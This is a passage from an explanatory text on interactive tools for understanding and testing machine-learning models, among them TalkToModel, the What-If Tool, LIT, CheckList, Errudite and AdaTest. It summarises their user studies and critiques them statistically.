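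TalkToModel uses a language model to translate this question into a short program that selects the patients over 30, adds 10 to their body mass index and runs the diabetes model. The system restricts the translation to a fixed set of operations, so the program can always run. It then puts the results into a prepared template, reporting that the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

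The language model doesn't write the answer, so it can't make up a percentage, but it can translate the question into the wrong program. The best version produced exactly the right program for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For programs whose structure it had not seen in training, those figures fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%. A wrong program can still run and give a correct answer to a question the user didn't ask. The templates restate the conditions, such as "age greater than 30", which helps an attentive user spot the mistake.

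Some answers are more certain than others, even when they all come from running the model. A prediction for a patient whose data has been changed is exactly what the model outputs, but the importance of a feature depends on the method used to estimate it. TalkToModel tries several methods and makes small random changes to the features that each one ranks highest. It normally keeps the method whose top features affect the prediction most.

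Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. Their participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level knowledge of it. Each person answered five questions with each interface, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient.

| Group and interface | Questions completed | Correct among those completed |
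|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among the health workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One person in the machine-learning group preferred to look at the data directly. The study shows that conversation makes facts about a model easier to find. Nearly half of the dashboard errors came from two questions that required several steps to look up. Participants didn't have to do the harder task of deciding whether to believe a prediction.

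### Computed answers and written answers

In newer assistants, a language model often writes the reply as well as interpreting the question. If an applicant asks what would happen with a higher income, the assistant can change the income, run the loan model and report the result. It can also write a plausible sentence about income and credit without running anything. That sentence may well be right, since higher incomes usually help, but the assistant could not tell from general knowledge about lending that asking for £900 works better than asking for £836.

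The two kinds of answer can look identical on the screen. To tell them apart, the user needs to see the input the model received and its output. Some later systems, including ECHO (2025), give the language model tools to call. LLMCheckup (2024), which examines language models themselves, offers both interpretability tools and self-explanations, the model's own written accounts of its answers.

An assistant can also combine computed explanations with written ones. In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds with AI support. In some conditions, participants saw only a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the classifier. In others, they also saw a narrative written by GPT-4o. The experiment measured how the narrative affected participants' understanding, confidence and accuracy.

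### Conversation and reliance on advice

An explanation should help people recognise bad advice as well as accept good advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

One group received advice without explanations. A second had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including counterfactuals and a "what if" form that ran the model on an applicant with altered details. Two more groups used the same tools through a scripted chat, and one of these chats also steered people back to the features they had relied on in their first decision. In the last group, GPT-4 interpreted free-form questions, chose among the tools and elaborated on their results.

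The last two columns of the table cover cases where a participant's first decision differed from the advice. They give the average share of correct advice that participants accepted and the average share of correct first decisions that they kept.

| Interface | Final accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Own correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
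| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat with steering | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

All four groups that saw explanations gave up their own correct decisions significantly more often than the group that saw none. The dashboard alone accounts for much of the increase, so conversation can't be the only cause. The scripted chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, but the GPT-4 chat was significantly worse.

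Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every group did worse than the 70% it would have achieved by always following the AI, so deferring too often did little harm in this task. It would do more harm where people know something important that the model doesn't.

He et al. write in their abstract that conversation improved understanding, but their detailed results don't support this. They found no significant difference in understanding between people who used the dashboard and people who used the scripted chats. People who used the GPT-4 chat were significantly worse than the other explanation groups at naming the model's important features.

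He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. This would account for the results, but fatigue may have contributed, since the GPT-4 group averaged 62 minutes, compared with 22 for the group without explanations. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their hypotheses, so that comparison is more exploratory. Because every explanation interface included all five tools, the experiment can't show whether asking "what if" protects people better than reading reasons does.

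Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, examine another possible cause in an experiment where 100 people tried to detect deceptive hotel reviews. They hypothesize that making an explanation system seem more human changes whether people think it is trying to assist or persuade them, and therefore how much they rely on it. If so, designers could make an assistant sound less human without removing the tools that run the model.

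## Changing an input and watching the output

The experiment by He and colleagues could not isolate the effect of letting people ask "what if". Suresh and colleagues came closer with their heartbeat interface. Their participants judged heartbeats with and without an editor that let them change the signal and rerun the model.

### What the heartbeat display contains

The model classifies each heartbeat as normal or as one of three kinds of arrhythmia. Supraventricular ectopic beats start in the wrong place above the heart's lower chambers, ventricular ectopic beats start in the lower chambers, and fusion beats combine a normal beat with a ventricular one.

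| Type of beat | Test beats the model gets wrong | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.4% | 89.3% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 29.5% | 2.7% |
| Fusion | 29.6% | 0.8% |

The model's overall accuracy is 98.3%, but labeling every beat normal would give about 89%. The model misclassifies nearly three in ten of the supraventricular and fusion beats, and both classes are rare in its training data. Developers often compensate for rare classes by training on altered copies of the examples they have. Suresh and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to see whether their display would reveal the shortage of examples.

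A bar chart shows how many of a beat's 50 nearest neighbours belong to each class. A row of 50 dots, coloured by class, shows the neighbours in order from most to least similar. The user can select any stretch of dots, and the interface overlays the waveforms of those beats.

The order of the dots can change how a physician reads the count. Suppose 40 neighbours are normal and 10 are fusion beats. If those 10 are the most similar to the patient's beat, "normal" is a less reliable prediction than the count suggests. The physician can also compare the waveforms without using numbers. When the curves nearly coincide and resemble the patient's beat, the training data contains plenty of beats like it. If the curves differ widely, either such beats are rare in the data or the network has learned the wrong features, and the display doesn't show which.

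The dots show the neighbours' rank but not their distance. Suresh and colleagues tried showing distance, but the dots overlapped, and a distance in embedding space means nothing to a physician anyway. Leaving distance out becomes a problem when users edit the input. The interface always finds 50 neighbours, even for a beat unlike anything in the training set, and the row of dots looks the same whether or not the neighbours are close, so the user has to notice a poor match from the waveforms.

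### Predicting the effect of a stretch

The editor can amplify, dampen, stretch or compress the whole signal or a part that the user selects. After each edit, a new row below the original shows the changed beat and its 50 neighbours. Lines connect the neighbours that appear in both rows, so a dense set of lines means the edit changed little.

Suresh and colleagues illustrate a test with a beat that the model labels supraventricular ectopic.

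1. **Hypothesis.** The physician sees that the beat is narrow. Narrowness is one sign of a supraventricular beat, so she suspects that it is behind the label.
2. **Prediction.** If she is right, a wider version of the beat should have more normal neighbours.
3. **Edit.** She stretches the beat. In the notation R(x, θ, s), this changes x and leaves θ and s alone.
4. **Comparison.** The new row does contain more normal beats, as she predicted.

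The result fits her hypothesis, but it also fits others. Stretching the whole signal also lengthens the gaps between the waves, so the width of the main spike may not be what moved the neighbours. She can narrow this down by stretching only the spike.

A harder problem is that nearly nine in ten training beats are normal, so an edit that merely makes a beat unusual could bring in normal neighbours for reasons unrelated to width. Some participants did get more normal neighbours from edits they expected to have the opposite effect. The physician could check for this by also trying an edit that should not make the beat look normal, such as compressing it. If that also brings in normal neighbours, the first result is weak evidence about narrowness.

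People can also use the editor without a specific hypothesis, by making several small changes that shouldn't affect the diagnosis. If the neighbours change drastically, the prediction is unstable. If they stay much the same, the prediction is stable but can still be wrong, because a network that mislabels a whole group of similar beats will usually mislabel a slightly stretched version of one too.

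The same design works for other kinds of data if the edits match how people think about the data. Suresh and colleagues argue against offering edits to individual pixels because people don't look at photographs that way. In their prototype for simple drawings, erasing the inner rings of an onion changed its neighbours almost entirely to blueberries, which suggests that the model associated inner rings with onions.

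### Fourteen participants and four wrong predictions

Suresh and colleagues recruited eleven physicians and three fourth-year medical students from their personal and professional networks. Each participant used three versions of the interface. One showed the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the waveform that mattered most according to LIME, the method CAIPI used for its explanations. Another had the neighbours without the editor, and the third had both. The researchers randomised the order of the two versions without the editor and always presented the version with it last.

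Each version had 12 beats, three from each class, and the model was wrong about four of them. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the model.

| Version | Agreement when the model was right | Agreement when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Neighbours | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Neighbours and editor | 0.67 | 0.50 |

People shown highlighting accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. With neighbours, they accepted far fewer wrong predictions and slightly more right ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical. But they did not necessarily identify the correct class themselves, because "not sure" counted as not agreeing. People who doubted a wrong prediction often just wanted more information about the signal or the patient, which may be the right response in a clinic.

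The editor made no measurable difference. Fourteen people each judged four wrong predictions per version, so 0.48 and 0.50 correspond to about 27 and 28 acceptances out of 56. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the two versions are treated as separate samples, the variation between participants is consistent with a true effect of up to about 0.2 in either direction.

The editor always came last, so its effect also can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. Everyone had already used the neighbour display, which should have helped them, but they were well into a session that averaged 52 minutes.

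The benefit of neighbours over highlighting is also less secure than it looks, because each version had only four wrong predictions. Each of those beats accounts for a quarter of the score. If everyone accepted one wrong prediction in the highlighting version and everyone rejected its counterpart in the neighbour version, that pair alone would produce the whole gap of 0.25. Participants' comments make this explanation less likely, because they describe a difference in how people reasoned.

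### What participants said as they worked

Participants thought aloud, and the researchers grouped their remarks by theme. With highlighting, seven people leaned towards the correct class and then talked themselves out of it. One began to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and found features to justify the model's answer. The highlights gave people little basis for disputing the model. One participant asked whether it was using the height or width of a highlighted section.

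Participants could compare a beat with its neighbours. Most of one beat's neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the supraventricular ones looked more like it and lacked a P-wave, the small bump that normally comes before the main spike. The participant correctly classified the beat as supraventricular.

Ten of the eleven physicians used the editor to form and test hypotheses, but none of the three students did. The students often said that they "didn't know enough" to think of something to test. Six participants, including two students, tried several small changes to see whether the prediction was stable. This use of the editor seems easier, since it requires only a sense of which changes should not matter.

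One physician's test supported a claim about the model, but she took it as support for the diagnosis. She was unsure about a beat that the model had labelled ventricular ectopic. She thought the beat was a little narrow, that narrowness was partly what "ventricular" meant, and that stretching it would make it normal. When she stretched it, the neighbours shifted as she had predicted, and she became more confident that the beat was ventricular. But another participant said that the main spike in a ventricular beat should be broad, which is the standard description. The first physician had predicted the model's response correctly, but possibly for a reason that was medically backwards.

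Five participants, including three of the ten who had tested hypotheses, got results they couldn't explain or use. Typically, they expected an edit to produce more neighbours from one of the arrhythmias but got more normal ones. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of those classes in the training data. The surprise led participants to rely less on the model in these cases, which was appropriate given its lower accuracy on arrhythmias. They didn't think of rarity as an explanation for the poor neighbours, though they understood it once the researchers explained it after the study. The interface could display how many training examples each class has.

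Suresh and colleagues also suggest generating counterfactuals automatically to propose edits for people who can't think of any. The physician would then judge which edits were realistic.

Participants rarely opened the editor when the neighbours agreed with one another. This saves time, but users are then unlikely to test the model's confident mistakes. It may also partly explain why the editor had so little effect on the agreement figures.

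### The What-If Tool

The heartbeat editor's four operations suit one kind of signal, whereas Wexler and colleagues designed the What-If Tool to work with many kinds of model, including ones that take tables, text or images. Google released it in September 2018 as part of TensorBoard, a dashboard for people who train models. The tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so users can probe the model without access to its parameters.

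Wexler and colleagues demonstrate it on census records, with two models that predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. One is a neural network and the other is a linear classifier, which adds up a fixed weight for each feature. They disagree about a person with capital gains of $3,411, whom the network places in the lower income group. The user can investigate this in three ways.

Changing the record's capital gains to $20,000 and running the network again raises its score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. This single change doesn't establish that larger gains always raise the score.

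The network places the **nearest person with the opposite prediction** in the higher income group. This person is slightly younger and works longer hours. Their capital gains are $0, which doesn't fit the conclusion from the edit. But this is a real record, so several things differ at once, and the age or the hours might account for the prediction.

**Plot the score as one feature varies.** This is a partial dependence plot. For a person x, the tool replaces one feature with a series of values v, leaves the others unchanged and plots the model's output each time:

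score(v) = f(x with the chosen feature set to v)

The plot shows that the network gives higher scores when capital gains are zero or large than when they are small. The linear classifier's score can only rise steadily as gains increase. About 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains, so a zero is weak evidence about income, and the network has learned to mostly ignore it.

A single edit from $3,411 to $20,000 could not have revealed this dip, and even the plot might not show it. By default, the plot uses ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If the gains run from zero to $100,000, those values are about $11,000 apart, and a dip at a few thousand dollars can fall between the first two. Users can choose a narrower range, but they would first have to suspect that there is something to find in it.

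### Changing the threshold for a group

The What-If Tool also lets users change the threshold that turns a model's score into a decision. When scores run from 0 to 1, the model usually predicts high income for scores above 0.5. Users can set a different threshold for each group and compare the results, or have the tool find thresholds that satisfy a chosen definition of fairness.

Suppose four men have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and four women have scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts high income for three of the men and one of the women. Demographic parity requires it to predict high income for the same share of each group. Thresholds of 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women would achieve this, with two men and two women predicted to have high incomes. In the census data, the tool also raises the threshold for men and lowers it for women. Its tables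 then show how many more mistakes of each kind the model would make for each group.

In the terms used for the mail program, the threshold is a setting s, and changing it leaves the people and the model as they were. This is still a "what if" question, but it is about a policy for using the model rather than how the model responds to an input.

Wexler and colleagues found that this part of the tool worked better with less interactivity. In an early version, every movement of a threshold immediately rearranged the data points on the screen, which confused users. The developers replaced the moving points with tables and charts that stay in place. When everything moves, it is hard for someone comparing a result with a prediction to see what changed.

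### Bugs and police stops

Wexler and colleagues report three cases in which people used the tool on their own models.

A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 data points and a model the company was already using. After editing some values by hand, the researcher checked the partial dependence plots and found that one was flat for every data point they looked at. The model seemed to ignore a feature that should have mattered a great deal. A bug in the surrounding code was preventing the feature from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed it for some time.

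A software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's future health measurement from an earlier one. The first version nearly always predicted higher values. The engineer noticed this difference in the editor's display of selected data points and then plotted the data. The cause was a bug that had swapped the first and last measurements in the first version's data. Ordinary accuracy checks had missed the bug because the test data contained the same swap, so the model was, in the engineer's words, "just solving a different problem". Wexler and colleagues don't report that the engineer edited any values.

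In the third case, MIT students studied stop-and-frisk searches by the Boston police. They trained a linear classifier on a sample from more than 150,000 records to imitate officers' decisions about whom to search or frisk. As they expected, age, gender and race mattered. They hadn't planned to look closely at the officer's identity, but when they looked up the nearest record with the opposite prediction, it often differed only in the officer and the time of the encounter. They concluded that the officer was the most important feature.

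The nearest record gave the students a hypothesis to test, so showing one might help the heartbeat participants who couldn't think of anything to test. The students' experience also shows how easily people can mistake a test of a model for a test of the world. Changing the officer in a record shows how the classifier responds. How well that response indicates what a different officer would have decided depends on how accurately the classifier reproduces police decisions, and on whether officers differ in ways that the records leave out, such as the kind of assignment they were on.

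These cases show that the tool can uncover real problems, including some that standard checks miss, but not how often it does. Wexler and colleagues chose them to illustrate their own tool, and they don't report how many people looked for problems and found none, or drew a wrong conclusion. They tested early versions with four teams and eight individuals at Google, and later held workshops for novices and for the public, but they did this to improve the design.

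The users in all three cases had technical skills. The developers came to expect this, and they describe their actual audience as computer science students, data scientists, product managers and machine-learning practitioners. A flat plot is useful to somebody who can then search the code for a bug, whereas a physician could only distrust the model or report the problem.

### Editing text

Text is easy to edit but hard to plot, because a sentence has no single number to vary. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for language models, usually called LIT, that combines an editor with several kinds of explanation.

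One of their examples is a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. To find out how it handles "not", they searched a standard test collection and found 56 sentences containing the word. The classifier labelled all of them correctly. This could mean that it has learned how negation changes meaning, or only that "not" tends to appear in negative reviews.

They then looked more closely at the review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the classifier correctly judged negative. A salience map, which highlights the words that most influenced a prediction, picked out "not" and "ultimate". Two edits tested this:

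| Edit | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| Delete "not" | Strongly positive |
| Replace "ultimate" with "worst" | Mildly positive |

Deleting "not" confirms that the word matters in this sentence, but both explanations predict the same change, so the deletion doesn't distinguish between them. The other edit is more informative because a classifier that treated "not" as negative wherever it appeared should have scored "not the worst" as negative. The mildly positive score suggests that the classifier combines "not" with the word it modifies, at least here. It may instead have learned "not the worst" as a stock phrase, which a less common wording could test.

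This sequence is worth copying because the user takes only a suggestion of what to edit from the explanation, then uses the edit to check it. PAIR's *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial from the Google research group behind both tools, recommends the same approach. Checking explanations this way offers some protection against the failure Ross and colleagues found, in which LIME pointed to a cancer measurement while the network relied on measurements of flowers. Changing the cancer measurement would have had less effect than the explanation implied.

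LIT can also generate edits automatically. It can swap chosen words, translate a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase, or search for a small change that flips the prediction. It records which sentence each new one came from, so the user can compare the two side by side.

To test a model for gender bias, Tenney and colleagues used sentences that mention two people, such as a technician and a customer, followed by a pronoun. The model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. A user can compare the model's output on two versions of a sentence that differ only in the pronoun, then check whether the difference holds across more sentences. When the pronoun referred to a worker in an occupation where fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% of the time for female ones.

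In their last example, Tenney and colleagues search the training data for the cause of an error by a news-summarising model, which had written that the cricketer Alastair Cook "was replaces as captain by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 training examples with the closest embeddings, much as the heartbeat interface retrieves similar beats. "Captain" appeared 34 times in these examples and "former" 16 times. Tenney and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data had made the faulty phrase likely. The hypothesis is plausible, but they didn't test it. Testing it would mean retraining the model without those examples, and LIT works only with trained models.

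All three examples come from LIT's developers, and the paper reports no user study. The heartbeat experiment, though small, is therefore better evidence of what happens when end users edit inputs.

### Where the two tools stand now

LIT has largely replaced the What-If Tool. RepositoryStats' *what if tool* dates the tool's latest release to October 2021. TensorBoard's release notes call the What-If Tool plugin "unsupported" and say that version 2.13 redirects users to LIT. Newcomers could easily miss this, because TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard* still presents the tool as available in TensorBoard.

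LIT has taken over many of its functions. Version 0.4 added partial dependence plots and separate thresholds for different groups, according to PAIR's *Releases*. In version 0.5, the L in LIT changed from "Language" to "Learning" because the tool now handled images and tables as well. Version 1.3, which SourceForge (2024) dates to October 2024, extended its tools for debugging prompts to models such as Gemini and Llama. As of April 2026, the latest release was 1.3.1, a minor update, although PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* page describes the project as under active development by a small team.

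Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* recommends the tool to people who write prompts, the instructions given to a language model. The user edits a prompt, runs the model again and sees which words or sentences of the prompt most influenced the answer. Google also promotes it as a way to include non-technical teams in probing models, returning to the What-If Tool's original aim of reaching a wider audience.

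Prompts make it harder to keep everything else fixed. Language models often choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a company that hosts a model may update it between two runs. If an answer changes after an edit, the edit may not be the reason. Users can switch off the randomness if the model has a setting for it. Otherwise, they can run the original prompt several times first to see how much the answers vary without any edit.

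## Testing a hypothesis on many inputs

A single edit proves little, even when a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose someone wants to know whether place names affect a classifier that labels messages to airlines as positive, neutral or negative. In a message that praises the view of the Golden Gate Bridge on the way into San Francisco, she changes the city to Denver, and the label changes from positive to neutral.

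The name of the city may have caused this, but there are other explanations. The edit also made the message one word shorter. It also created a message nobody would write, since Denver has no Golden Gate Bridge, and classifiers can behave oddly on text unlike their training data. Or the original message may have been a borderline case, where almost any edit would have changed the result. Physicians using the heartbeat editor faced the same uncertainty when stretching a beat gave it normal neighbours.

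A sound test starts with a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "replacing one city with another doesn't change the classifier's label". The user decides in advance what counts as a failure, then makes the same change to many messages of the kind the classifier will handle, keeps everything else fixed and counts the failures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested commercial sentiment classifiers this way. To avoid counting trivial changes, they recorded a failure only if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

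It also helps to count what happens after a change that should be irrelevant. Their results for tweets to airlines show why:

| Change to the tweet | Google's classifier failed | Amazon's classifier failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a place name with another | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a random link or username | 13.4% | 24.8% |

Amazon's classifier was more sensitive to a meaningless link than to a new place name, so its 14.8% result is weak evidence that it responds to places in particular. The evidence that Google's classifier does so is somewhat stronger, although tweets that mention places may differ from other tweets in other ways.

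### How many tries are enough

If the true failure rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier passes all five of five tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 45%, because a classifier that fails on 45% of messages will still pass five tests in a row about one time in twenty. The limit falls to 14% after 20 tests without a failure, 5% after 60 and 1% after 300.

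When some tries fail, the measured failure rate is an estimate with a margin on both sides. Fourteen failures in 200 pairs of messages is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 11%. If the company had decided to accept a failure rate of up to 5%, this test would be too small to show whether the classifier meets that standard. Seventy failures in 1,000 pairs is also 7%, but the interval narrows to between 5.6% and 8.8%, so the classifier probably fails too often.

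These intervals account only for chance variation. They assume the messages are a random sample of the ones that matter, and a larger sample does not correct a biased selection.

### Finding every case that fits

Researchers who study a language model's mistakes often read a sample of them and sort them by apparent cause. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers that did this and found that they sampled 50 to 200 mistakes, often less than 5% of the total. Looking only at mistakes also hides how often the model succeeds on similar inputs. The Errudite tool has a query language for finding every case that fits a precise description, whether the model got it right or wrong. The user can then apply one rewriting rule to the whole group.

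They demonstrate it on BiDAF, a model that answers a question by selecting words from a passage. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it picked John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten experts in their user study independently suggested that BiDAF is easily distracted by other names, dates or numbers of the same type as the correct answer.

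A query found 192 mistakes that fitted this description, or 5.7% of all BiDAF's mistakes. This seems to support the idea, but potential distractors made almost no difference overall. When the right answer was a name, date or number, BiDAF was exactly right 80% of the time, and when the passage also contained others of the same kind, it was still right 79% of the time. Wu and colleagues also point to its 88% accuracy when it chose an answer of the right kind. That figure is less informative because a correct answer is always of the right kind, so the condition removes only mistakes.

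Distractors could still have caused those particular 192 mistakes. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced each wrong answer in the passage with the symbol "#" and ran BiDAF again. It switched to the correct answer in 91 cases and to a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it selected the same place, which now contained only the "#".

They take the 91 corrections as evidence that the distractor caused the mistakes. But the rewrite also removed BiDAF's first choice, and some second choices would have been right whatever caused the original mistake. Applying the same rule to mistakes where the wrong answer was of a different kind would show how many corrections to expect without a distractor.

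The user study lasted 90 minutes per person, and all ten participants had built models of this type. One task was to write a query that reproduced a category from an earlier published analysis, "imprecise answer boundaries". Participants were confident that they had captured it, rating their accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, but their queries covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of BiDAF's mistakes, a threefold difference. One person counted answers that were off by up to two words at either end, while another required a high overlap with the correct answer. People can interpret a hypothesis in ordinary words this differently even when it sounds precise.

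Participants then explored the model freely and reported 2.1 findings each on average. They rated the query language 4.8 for usefulness but the rewriting rules only 3.6, and a few worried that rewriting would have side effects. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people reach more correct conclusions with Errudite than by reading a sample.

### Building tests from templates

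Errudite can only search existing data, where an important pattern may be rare. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, creates new examples from templates. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with three negations, four verbs and five nouns produces 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 sentences, all of which a classifier should label negative. Google's classifier failed on 76.4% of the sentences in a test built from this template. CheckList also uses a language model to suggest words for the blanks.

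It has three types of test. Write f for the model and t for a change to the input x:

| Type of test | What should hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | f(x) = the known answer | "I didn't love the food" is negative |
| Invariance | f(t(x)) = f(x) | A new place name leaves the label alone |
| Directional expectation | f(t(x)) moves only in the expected direction | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make a tweet more positive |

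Invariance and directional tests don't require correct labels, so users can run them on any collection of unlabelled messages.

Templates can expose weaknesses that ordinary test data doesn't reveal. Two research classifiers were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation. But when a neutral phrase separated the negation from the positive word, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", they failed 74% and 30% of the time. The classifier in the Language Interpretability Tool's demonstration could have had a similar weakness, even though it classified 56 sentences with "not" correctly.

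Reversing a template can also separate two explanations for a model's errors. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a reading model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was the one who was not a doctor, it wrongly chose her only 3.2% of the time, so simply ignoring "not" doesn't explain the difference. With "secretary", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%.

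In their controlled user study, 18 people with some experience in language processing spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. A third worked without help, a third received a list of capabilities to test, such as handling negation and typing errors, and a third received both the list and the template tools.

| Average per person | No help | List only | List and templates |
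|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list, which suggests that people mainly needed ideas about where to look. The templates mainly increased the number of examples. Five examples without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. With 198 independent examples, that limit would fall to 1.5%, but sentences from one template are so alike that the real limit is higher. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but a person who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

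Passing a template test is also limited evidence of how a model behaves outside the template. The commercial classifiers correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them fair.

### Having a language model write the tests

CheckList's users still have to think of the templates. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022), a language model proposes the tests. The tool, AdaTest, starts with a few examples on a topic and puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes similar ones. AdaTest runs the new examples through the model under test and sorts them by how badly that model did. The user looks at the top few and keeps the valid ones. AdaTest uses these in the next prompt, so the suggestions gradually focus more on inputs the tested model handles badly.

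In one user's session, for example, a sentiment classifier gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. Over several rounds, the user accepted variations about pizza (0.28) and Thai escargot (0.6), and arrived at "I didn't think the eggs were very good" (0.94).

Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with 24 Americans who had no background in programming or machine learning, half of them progressive and half conservative. Participants looked for acceptable political comments that a content-moderation model would wrongly label toxic. For each side's opinions, they had five minutes to write comments themselves, with the model's score updating at every keystroke, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as without it. Because AdaTest always came second, practice could explain part of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg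 estimate its effect at no more than a factor of 2.5. In a separate experiment, ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

A failure counts only if the expected answer is right, and a language model can't be relied on to get that answer right. In the political study, other people checked whether they could see themselves posting the comments, and they approved comments about half as often when the writer had been imitating the opposite side. Someone who accepts or rejects suggestions on behalf of a group she doesn't belong to may therefore record many failures that the group would not consider failures.

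AdaTest's counts also don't indicate how often a model fails. Suppose a classifier fails on 2% of sentences about a topic, and the language model writes 100 typical ones. Two of them fail, AdaTest puts both near the top, and a user who looks at the first ten sees a failure rate of 20%. The next rounds start from those two, so the share of failures rises further. CheckList had found failure rates of 0% and 4% on two topics where AdaTest's users found many failures in the same commercial classifier. The results differ because CheckList measured the rate on a fixed set of simple sentences, while AdaTest searched for exceptions. To learn how common a newly found failure is, a user would have to draw a fresh sample independently of the search.

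A model also needs testing on new inputs after a repair. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a classifier on neutral sentences about immigration that it had wrongly called negative. The retrained classifier then labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral too, apparently because it had learned that anything about immigration is neutral. Another round of testing exposed this shortcut, which the original tests could not have done because they had become training data.

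*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) presents AdaTest++, which gives users more control over what the language model proposes. Users can type a request such as "Write sentences about friendship" instead of relying on examples to convey the topic. AdaTest++ also adds a "Not Sure" label to "Pass" and "Fail", because people's idea of a correct answer often develops as they see more cases.

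Rastogi and colleagues designed part of the tool by watching six researchers, who had each studied harm from algorithms for more than seven years, test a sentiment classifier for about an hour. The researchers spent 20 minutes starting from scratch and another 20 building on known failures. One asked for a list of controversial topics from Reddit. Another began with clearly positive and negative statements, found no failures, and moved on to "slightly positive" ones. Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into ready-made prompts for less experienced users. Industry practitioners then used the tool on GPT-3 and a Microsoft sentiment classifier, and found failures on 26 topics, some of which earlier audits had rarely reported. The number of topics indicates how broad the search was, but doesn't measure how much the ready-made prompts contributed to it.

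*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, also from 2022, extends the approach to images. A user describes a group of images, such as stop signs, and the tool retrieves matching ones from a large collection.

### Testing ideas that are hard to define

Some groups of inputs are easy to recognise but hard to capture in a query or template. A forum moderator may recognise a veiled insult without being able to list the words that make it one. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023), the doctoral thesis that also covers the heartbeat interface, presents a tool for such cases called Kaleidoscope. The user picks a few real comments, and the tool finds others with similar embeddings. The user adds the ones that belong, searches again from the larger set, and then states how the model should treat the whole group.

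Suresh compared Kaleidoscope with the two earlier approaches by using each to test whether a moderation model would flag political comments, which break the rules of Reddit's r/funny forum.

| Method | Comments in the test | Comments the model failed to flag |
|---|---|---|
| CheckList (two sets of templates) | 30,600 and 8,800 | 99% and 86% |
| Errudite | 124 | 80% |
| Kaleidoscope | 272 | 66% |

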